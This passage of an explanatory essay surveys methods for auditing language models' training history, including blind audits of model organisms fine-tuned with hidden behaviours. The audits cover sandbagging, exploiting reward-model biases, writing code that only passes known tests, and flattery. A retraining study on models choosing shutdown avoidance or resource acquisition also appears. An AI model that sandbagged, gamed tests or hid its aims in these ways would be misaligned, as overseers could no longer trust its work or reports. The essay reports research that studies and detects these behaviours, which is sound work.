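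A low p-value also doesn't prove that the suspect model inherited the parent's weights. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of several sizes from scratch on the same data in the same order. Each model's behaviour correlates strongly with that order, though none descends from another. If the parent's data order is public, a developer could likewise train a new model on the same data in that order without copying the weights. This is unlikely if the order is secret.

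Showing that one model descends from another also doesn't reveal how it was trained afterwards. The Allen Institute fine-tuned one version of OLMo 2 on examples and trained another on preferences. Tests for descent from OLMo 2 gave p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both models clearly come from OLMo 2, but the p-values don't indicate what the later training taught them.

The test is of little use for detecting distillation. Potts reports that in pilot experiments, his co-authors could detect training on a parent's outputs only when the set of outputs was enormous, possibly as large as the parent's own training data. So even if OpenAI had run the test on V3, a negative result would not have ruled out that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's answers.

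### Accusations based on account records

A company that suspects distillation can instead look at who has been using its service. Anthropic did this before accusing three Chinese laboratories in February 2026.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
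| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic published an approximate example of a prompt but not the logs or account details, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. That check matters because the laboratories allegedly bought access through resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and used the same announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China, so an independent examination of the logs would be valuable.

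If the attribution is right, the laboratories collected Claude's answers, but that doesn't establish that they trained on them. Anthropic inferred that they did from what the accounts asked for. Sometimes the accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. They also asked it to grade answers, which could provide a reward signal but could also be part of an ordinary evaluation. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The number of answers collected is large enough to matter, since the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had used only about 5,000 of o1's answers. But none of this measures how much any released model learned from Claude.

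Anthropic's announcement includes no reply from the three laboratories. DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion about OpenAI five months earlier. It told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1, its reasoning model, had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek accepted that R1's base model had probably picked up AI-generated text from the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked without OpenAI's examples. The replications show that DeepSeek didn't need those examples, but not that it didn't use them. DeepSeek's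 denial was also about OpenAI's models, not Claude.

A company could help connect the account records with a model's training by inserting canaries into its answers to suspicious accounts, then testing for them in models the laboratory later released. With an open-weight model such as V3, the company could read the necessary probabilities directly.

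## Recovering what a model was fine-tuned to do

Suppose a shop downloads a customer-service model from a public website. The shop knows the model was fine-tuned from OLMo 2, but it wants to know what else somebody trained the model to do, such as recommend one supplier's products. Membership inference is little help because the shop has no particular text to test.

### Blind audits

Researchers use blind audits to measure how well investigators handle this problem. One team fine-tunes a model to have a hidden trait, and a second team tries to identify the trait without being told what it is. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, a term from biology. Because the first team knows the trait, it can count the second team's failures as well as its successes, as Peirce's rules require.

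In a 2025 audit that several later studies have built on, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models. For example, if a reward model gave extra credit to answers that ended with a proverb, a model with this objective would add proverbs whether or not users wanted them. Such an objective can look like dozens of unrelated habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

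In a later audit by the UK AI Security Institute, the hidden trait was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models, although some examined the models' internals.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have learned the answer can't audit the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an agent as the auditor, meaning a language model that can use tools and plan its own investigation. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Asking the models directly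 rarely reveals these behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. They fine-tuned the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The agent then questioned each model and made ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right.

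| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's activations | 22.3% |

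The three best tools used another language model to write many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools.

Models trained on documents were much easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. With text completion, the agent succeeded in about 85 per cent of its attempts on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate of 58.0 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on demonstrations. A likely reason is that models trained on documents were trained to continue a document, which is also what they do in text completion.

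### Finding a behaviour is not finding its cause

AuditBench scores whether the agent finds the behaviour. An agent that reports "this model flatters its users" gets full credit whether the model was trained on conversations full of flattery or on documents about flattery. The agent never has to identify which of these very different training histories produced the behaviour.

The pattern of successes is weak evidence of how a model was fine-tuned. If text completion reveals a behaviour that later tests confirm, the figures above give a likelihood ratio of about 85/31, or 2.7, in favour of fine-tuning on documents rather than demonstrations. This applies only to models fine-tuned in one of these two ways.

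AuditBench also makes it easier than usual to infer the aim of a fine-tune from the model's behaviour. The agent is told to look for a planted behaviour, so finding it also reveals what the researchers intended. An auditor of an ordinary model can't assume that a behaviour was intended. Harmful advice, for example, may be a by-product of training on insecure code, or the base model may already have given it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent can report a real trait that nobody planted. An auditor could check for this by asking the original Llama the same questions.

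The success rates also don't show how often an accusation would be right. An agent counted as successful may have made nine wrong predictions along with the correct one, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour. To estimate a false positive rate, researchers would also have to test the agent on models with no planted behaviour and let it answer "nothing".

In many cases, agents failed even though they had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. An analysis of its activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents who read an accurate description of this mistook it for sycophancy. Frankfurt noticed this problem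 in Peirce's schema, which helps only someone who has already thought of the right hypothesis.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the model it came from. They run both models on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they then calculate:

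δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, with averages of (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) before fine-tuning and (0.2, 1.6, −0.5) afterwards. The difference δ would be (0, 0.6, 0). Both models process the same text, so subtracting the averages cancels most of what the text contributes and leaves a change that fine-tuning makes whatever the text is about.

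Minder and colleagues interpret δ in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that repeats each word, and see which words the model produces. They also add a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". With the second, the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

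They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send the models five prompts. They then graded its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent identified the broad aim (a grade of at least 2) for 91 per cent of 33 model organisms. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. However, a grade of 2 is easy to get. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent only had to say that the subject was medicine or that the advice was bad. The agent with the differences earned at least a 4 for 30 per cent of the organisms, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

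This method comes closer to recovering training data than AuditBench does, but it can still be wrong about the data. One of the model organisms had learned to love cats through subliminal learning, by being fine-tuned on number sequences. The agent wrongly concluded that developers had fine-tuned the model on "cat- and pet-centered content", but it still received the top grade because the graders asked only what the model had learned to love.

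### Does artificial training exaggerate the signal?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the signal is a form of overfitting. If every example in a dataset is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. This is what we would expect if the models had learned to favour the fine-tuning subject everywhere.

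Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. In one small Llama model, however, the added text also weakened the false facts the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so some of the signal may have disappeared because the model had learned less.

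Minder and colleagues found little or no detectable trace of the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which covers many subjects. Fine-tuning on a single professional field left a weaker trace than the artificial datasets did, but they could still partly detect it. The 91 per cent success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a large developer's post-training. It may be a better guide for the shop's customer-service model, if its maker trained it on little except customer service. In either case, finding no signal is weak evidence against a hidden aim, because a developer could have mixed the relevant examples with others.

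Artificial training can also make a trait harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 public model organisms that followed hidden decision rules and retrained each from the same starting model with a different method. Many of the originals had become worse at ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, recovered the rules better in the models whose general abilities improved most with retraining. Success on a damaged model organism may therefore overestimate or underestimate success on a normal model, depending on the tool.

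Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, audit a model without access to the original by comparing it with a panel of four other models. They use patterns learned from the panel to describe as much of the audited model's activity as possible, then look for structure in what is left over. They planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and the planted objective ranked first among the leftover patterns in all six tests. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the method also found a pattern that nobody had planted, connected with emergency powers and law and order. Wu and Che say only that Qwen differs from that panel on the prompts they used. The pattern could have come from the pretraining text, so it doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen to hold a political view.

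### Guessing the subject of the training data

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tests whether a classifier can tell what kind of text a developer used for fine-tuning. Rane fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets, twice each, to produce 36 models. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. He then gave every model the same 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."

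Rane tested the classifier on datasets left out of its training, because it could otherwise have recognised a dataset by its usual effects. For each dataset, he removed the two models trained on it, trained the classifier on the other 34 models, and used it to predict the subject of the two he had removed.

| Evidence given to the classifier | Correct out of 36 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about the changes in the weights | 15 | 0.417 |
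| Activations | 22 | 0.611 |
| Outputs, with or without token probabilities | 23 | 0.639 |
| Guessing among five subjects | about 7 | 0.200 |

Rane fixed the prompts, the tests and the scoring before training any models, so he couldn't have chosen them to suit the results. But the two models trained on each dataset learned from the same examples, so they aren't independent tests. Allowing for this, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy from outputs runs from 0.417 to 0.861. The classifier almost certainly did better than chance, but its true accuracy could be well below or well above 0.64.

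The outputs gave better results than the weight statistics. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because Rane gave the classifier 48 summary statistics rather than the weights themselves. These statistics mostly describe the sizes of the weight changes and discard their directions. As he suggests, the weights probably contained the missing information.

The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, and the training answers in both subjects are written step by step in symbols. This suggests that it was detecting a style that several kinds of training data can produce.

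The classifier also has to choose one of five subjects, so it would assign a model fine-tuned on legal contracts to medicine, code or one of the other three. This is another case of choosing the best of a bad lot. An investigator would also need to know the suspect model's base model and fine-tune many copies of it for comparison. Rane's result is still useful because it shows that ordinary answers to ordinary questions can reveal something about the training data, even when the investigator has no particular dataset in mind.

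*Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparison models, in this case to infer whether a developer fine-tuned a model on an original prompt or on a version rewritten by another language model. The method needs token probabilities and assumes the investigator already knows that one of the two versions was in the training data.

### Testing a suspicion with more training

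An investigator who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by training the model a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour but allow only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this with the ratio:

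R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

If a judge gives the model 3.2 out of 10 for the behaviour after limited training and 5 after full training, R is 3.2/5, or 0.64. Dividing by the full-training score accounts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others.

Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as omitting warnings about danger, that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would check its answers. Without that instruction, ten ways of prompting the models failed to distinguish the faulty ones from their partners. After limited training, the faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its partner did in all five pairs.

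They also tried the method on behaviour that nobody had planted for the experiment. Other researchers had searched a very large number of prompts and found some that made a Qwen model claim to have run code it couldn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the available weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, but Qwen's developers probably trained the model to avoid insults and drug recommendations. That training, and not only the lack of a hidden tendency, may explain why it learned these behaviours more slowly.

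The result depends heavily on what fraction of the weights can change during training. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, the models with and without the behaviour look alike. An investigator therefore has to try several fractions and compare the suspect model with control models or behaviours. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

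A high R doesn't identify the original training data. In a test on seven AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues chose examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. One model that was sceptical of AI regulation learned unusually quickly to dismiss a company's internal safety checks, although it had rarely done so before. An investigator who tested only for dismissing safety checks could correctly conclude that earlier training had inclined the model that way, but still be wrong about what that training had taught.

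### Asking the model

An easier approach is to ask a model about itself, and fine-tuned models sometimes answer correctly. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, then asked the models to describe their attitude to choosing between lotteries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "Risk-seeking" as an example of the answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example "The code I write is insecure", from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had not trained the models to describe themselves.

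These answers might reflect knowledge of the training or of the disposition it produced. The word "risk-seeking" fits both the training examples, which contained risky choices, and the finished model, which makes them. But the answer doesn't specify whether the model learned from examples or rewards, or who chose them.

A fairly simple mechanism could produce such an answer. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that adding a single vector to a model's activations could reproduce nearly all the effects of this kind of fine-tuning. The same change that makes the model choose riskier lotteries could also make it more likely to describe itself as risk-seeking. It would then describe itself accurately without any record of its training.

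A study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain as a general leaning towards one word. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different considerations, such as price and size. They found that the models could state these weights accurately without observing their own choices, which suggests that the models had access to quite detailed information about how they made decisions. But the same weights also determined the right answers in the training data, so this result doesn't separate knowledge of the training from knowledge of the present disposition either.

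### When the training and the present model differ

To tell whether a model's self-descriptions reflect its training data or its current behaviour, researchers need a model for which the two differ. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own past behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved. Their self-descriptions then partly reflected the old behaviour in the training data, which made them less accurate about the models' current behaviour.

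Blandfort and Pawar also tested 12 models without this extra training. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They also asked each model to predict these rates for different situations.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
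| Its answers about AI assistants in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI assistants in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI assistants in general. They also described themselves too favourably. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. A chatbot's denial that it flatters people is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't.

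These results don't contradict Betley's. Fine-tuning only on risky choices gives a model one strong, unusual disposition, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about differences between situations in models with broad training. As with activation differences, narrow training seems easier to recover than broad training.

### Training models to describe themselves

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models' self-descriptions more reliable. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known behaviours, then trained a single introspection adapter, a small set of added weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. An investigator can attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same model and ask the fine-tuned model how it behaves.

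An AuditBench agent with this adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for text completion, so the advantage may be very small. The adapter was more useful for the UK institute's sandbagging models. It reported sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers from those models, compared with 15.8 per cent from models with other hidden behaviours. Such an answer is therefore only about twice as likely from a sandbagging model as from the others, but this is stronger evidence than the earlier methods had provided.

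Shenoy and colleagues also used the adapter on a copy of Marks's model organism that other researchers had made by training Llama to exploit reward models' biases. With the adapter, the model described 16 of its 52 known habits, compared with two without it. The researchers hadn't directly trained one of the 16, so the model can't simply have been repeating its training examples. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An investigator would have had to infer this from the habits, much as the human teams had to infer it from other evidence.

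The adapters also make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested seven planted behaviours and found that when an introspection adapter missed one, it consistently reported a wrong behaviour, so repeating the question would not expose the error. The paper's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it requires the fine-tuning dataset, which an outsider seldom has.

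An adapter's answers mean different things depending on how researchers chose the correct answers for its training. Shenoy and colleagues used the behaviour they had planted as the correct answer. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead used measured changes in behaviour. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public website Hugging Face and compared each one's responses to harmful requests with those of its original model. They scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance and trained the adapter to describe the change in the average score. The adapter also worked on fine-tuned models and kinds of harm that were not in its training data.

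Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service conversations, and the model's average score for requests about cybercrime rises from 1.5 to 2.3. With Yoshida's kind of adapter, the model should report that it has become more willing to help with cybercrime. That report would be correct, even though the training data included no conversations about cybercrime and the company did not intend to change how the model answered such requests.

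## Evidence from checkpoints, retraining and training records

A company can find out whether fine-tuning made its model more helpful to cybercriminals by sending the same requests to the original model. Developers, and outsiders who work with open models, can often also examine copies saved during training, trace an output to particular texts, retrain a model with one thing changed, or check a developer's records against the weights.

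### Comparing a chatbot with its base model

If a chatbot's base model already flatters, post-training didn't introduce the habit. Finding no flattery in the base model is weaker evidence that post-training did introduce it, because a base model can have a tendency that its usual output doesn't show.

A base model continues text of every kind. Given a business plan and the question "What do you think?", it may produce another page of the plan or a reply from a rude stranger. But if the text says that an AI assistant is replying, it may flatter in most of its continuations. Post-training that only taught the model to answer as an assistant would then bring out the flattery, even if it never rewarded flattery. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a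 particular role.

This affects the invented example with three possible sources of flattery, where the probability that pretraining text was the source fell from 0.22 to 0.03 because the base model did not flatter. The investigator had assumed that if pretraining text was the source, the base model had only a 0.1 chance of not flattering in the test. If the test never mentioned an assistant, that chance might be more like 0.6, and the probability of pretraining text would fall only to 0.18. An investigator should therefore try the base model with several kinds of prompt, including a written conversation with an assistant, before concluding that it lacks the trait.

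### Dating a trait

A series of checkpoints narrows down when a trait appeared. If the checkpoint from step 50,000 doesn't flatter users and the one from step 51,000 does, nothing after step 51,000 can have started the habit. Training before step 50,000 may still have started it, since a trait may be latent before it becomes visible.

A trait's cause may not be the last thing the developer did before it appeared. If the developer added a set of customer-service emails at step 50,000 and also changed the size of the weight updates, either change could be responsible, or the emails may have produced the trait only because of something the model had learned much earlier. In the experiments with random rewards, the same answers and rewards improved a mid-training checkpoint much more than an earlier one.

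Similar problems arise when researchers use checkpoints to study a model's internals. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a study of how small models learn to distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability began to appear around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In one model, certain attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, began linking "lamb" to "marinated" at the same time. Trott points out that this timing doesn't show that the heads contributed to the ability, so he and his co-author disabled them at each checkpoint. This reduced performance more than disabling random heads did, except early in training, before the model had learned to distinguish the meanings. Some of the ability remained, especially in larger models, so these heads were only part of the explanation.

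The timing of a change in behaviour can also be misleading about its cause. One of Tice's models seemed to behave better and better during mid-training, even though the researchers were still adding documents about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. Someone who saw only the dates might have credited those documents with the improvement.

A date from one training run may also not apply to another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that even broad findings can depend on the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights, among other things.

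### Inferring objectives from a series of checkpoints

Investigators can learn more from checkpoints if they also have the reward used in training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to describe in ordinary words what a reward encouraged. Their method, Obj-Disco, builds a list of objectives by repeating four steps:

1. Take 100 random prompts and keep the 25 for which the current list predicts the reward worst.
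2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to suggest objectives.
3. Choose the suggestion that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Add it to the list only if a panel of language models can score answers for it consistently, and if the scores follow a simple trend during training.

The result is a weighted list. For a reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the weights in one run were 0.35 for clear and specific practical advice, 0.27 for longer answers, and 0.08 for "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts".

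Chen and colleagues tested such lists by training new models to pursue the listed objectives, then scoring those models with the original reward. The new models earned over 90 per cent of the score of the model trained on the original reward, both for rewards the researchers had built from three known objectives and for several public reward models. A list that passes this test is a good substitute for the reward, but another list might pass too, since different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

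In 34 trials with the helpfulness reward, Obj-Disco listed a harmful objective in 58.8 per cent and would have given a developer no warning in the rest. Asking a language model for the whole list at once never revealed a harmful objective. Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance revealed one in 44.1 per cent of trials, and the difference from Obj-Disco could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). When Obj-Disco compared only the first and last checkpoints, it succeeded in one trial out of four, compared with three out of four for the full series. This suggests that the intermediate checkpoints help, but four trials are too few to be confident.

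Chen and colleagues then replaced a harmful objective with a corrective one, trained the model again and ran Obj-Disco ten more times, and it listed no harmful objectives. If each run still had a 58.8 per cent chance of finding one, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 7,000, so the correction probably worked. The ten runs are also some evidence about the false positive rate, but a rate as high as 26 per cent would still produce no false alarms in ten runs about 5 per cent of the time.

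Obj-Disco can't tell an outsider what reward a commercial chatbot received, because it needs both the checkpoints and the reward's own scores.

### Tracing an output to training texts

Data attribution estimates which training examples made an output more probable. Many methods use influence functions, which estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more in training. The basic formula is:

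Influence of z on q = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is a training text, q is the output we want to explain, and ℓ is the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how quickly the loss on z changes as each of the model's weights changes. H is a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Counting z more heavily in training moves the weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and the formula estimates how much that movement reduces the loss on q. A positive influence means z made q more probable.

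Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇ℓ(q) = (2, 1) and ∇ℓ(z) = (3, −1), and H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) = (1.5, −1), and the influence is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If the training data contained 1,000 texts, removing z would raise the loss on q by about 2/1,000 = 0.002.

For a model with a billion weights, H would contain a billion billion numbers, so researchers have to approximate it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also makes the common assumption that the trained weights are roughly those that minimise the average loss. Developers usually stop training before the weights reach that minimum, and the order of the data affects the final weights.

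The question "which texts caused this output?" can mean two things, because the order of the training data matters. Biderman and colleagues note that some methods estimate what would happen if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model. Data seen later in training have a larger effect. A letter that happened to appear in the last hour of training could therefore influence the actual model strongly, but have little influence on average across reshuffled runs. Someone investigating a model's training history usually wants to know about the actual run.

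Researchers can check an attribution by retraining the model without the texts it identifies. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses this check to compare three influence-function methods on models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Even at this scale, scoring all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scored only a sample. They also warn that a model may acquire a trait by combining what it learned from many examples, so removing any particular set of texts may not isolate the cause. Retraining to check the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about 2,700 times as much text as the largest run in *Under the Influence*, so a method that passes these tests could still fail on a modern chatbot.

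If the training data are public, as they are for OLMo, an investigator can search them. A search can show that a passage is present, but not that it affected the output. It can also miss texts that affected the output without sharing any words with it. In the subliminal learning experiments, searching the fine-tuning data for "cat" would have found nothing, because the model's preference for cats came from sequences of numbers. An influence function could in principle identify those sequences, but it could also rank them wrongly, so the investigator would still need to train a model without them to test their effect.

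### Training again with the cause removed or added

Retraining is the most direct test of a suspected cause. Tice and colleagues used it to study whether models learn to behave badly from training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on another 50 billion. One model was trained on ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

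The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action could help an AI pursue its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and set aside the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
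|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is convincing because it is large and extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI also made a substantial difference, but the filter took out neutral and favourable discussion as well as stories about evil machines, so the experiment doesn't show which removal was responsible.

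There is only weak evidence that training on documents about badly behaved AI makes models behave worse. The increase in misaligned actions from 45 to 51 per cent didn't extend to the new scenarios. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run used about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Their error bars reflect only variation between prompt wordings. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so 51 per cent doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions.

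The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training and tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with documents about well-behaved AI still made misaligned choices in only 9 per cent of cases, against 34 per cent for the model with ordinary data. But the model with documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Someone who tested only the finished models might conclude that the documents about badly behaved AI had improved the model's behaviour even before post-training.

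### A cheaper approximation to retraining

Changing the pretraining data normally means repeating all the later stages too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid this with a method they call grafting. They fine-tune the base model on synthetic documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the existing post-trained model:

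New weights = post-trained weights + change learned by the base model

They tried this with documents describing four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for showing the behaviour rose from 24.5 to 53.6 in a Qwen model and from 27.2 to 42.5 in Llama 3.3 70B. Training Llama on the documents after post-training produced a much higher score, 74.6, so grafting can make a cause look weaker than training after post-training does.

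However, direct training had more side effects. The directly trained Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent probability of being real, compared with 25 per cent for the grafted model and 1 per cent for the original. Nutter and colleagues also trained one model in the normal order, with mid-training followed by post-training. On several measures of how coherent a model's beliefs and preferences were, the grafted model was closer to this model than the directly trained one was. An investigator who adds a suspected cause at the wrong stage may therefore produce effects that the original training would not have had.

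### Is a sufficient cause the actual cause?

If adding certain documents makes a small model misbehave, those documents are enough to cause the misbehaviour under that training recipe, but they may not have caused the same misbehaviour in another company's chatbot. That company may have used no such documents, or too few to matter. Its post-training may have cancelled their effect, as Tice and colleagues' may have done. Its model may also be much larger, and Tice and colleagues say nobody yet knows how these effects change with size.

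Even if the chatbot's training data did include the documents, something else may have produced the behaviour. Retraining the chatbot without the suspected cause would often settle the matter, but it can mislead when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose a developer used both a reward for flattery and flattering sample answers, and trained three more versions to find out which mattered:

| Training | Conversations with flattery |
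|---|---|
| Reward and sample answers | 70% |
| Reward only | 68% |
| Sample answers only | 66% |
| Neither | 10% |

In this invented example, removing either cause alone hardly changes anything, so a developer who stopped there might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that together they account for most of the flattery, but not which one established the habit in the original model. To find out, the developer could check whether the model already flattered after learning from the sample answers and before receiving any rewards.

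### Checking records against the weights

A model's training history is easier to infer if the developer has records of what it trained the model on, but the records may be false. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check them in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives an auditor the training data in order, the code, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The auditor runs tests that take little compute on every part of the record and repeats only the parts of training that look suspicious, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original.

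The main test uses the same effect as the test for a parent's training order: a model predicts a text best soon after training on it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates:

M(d, W) = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on d

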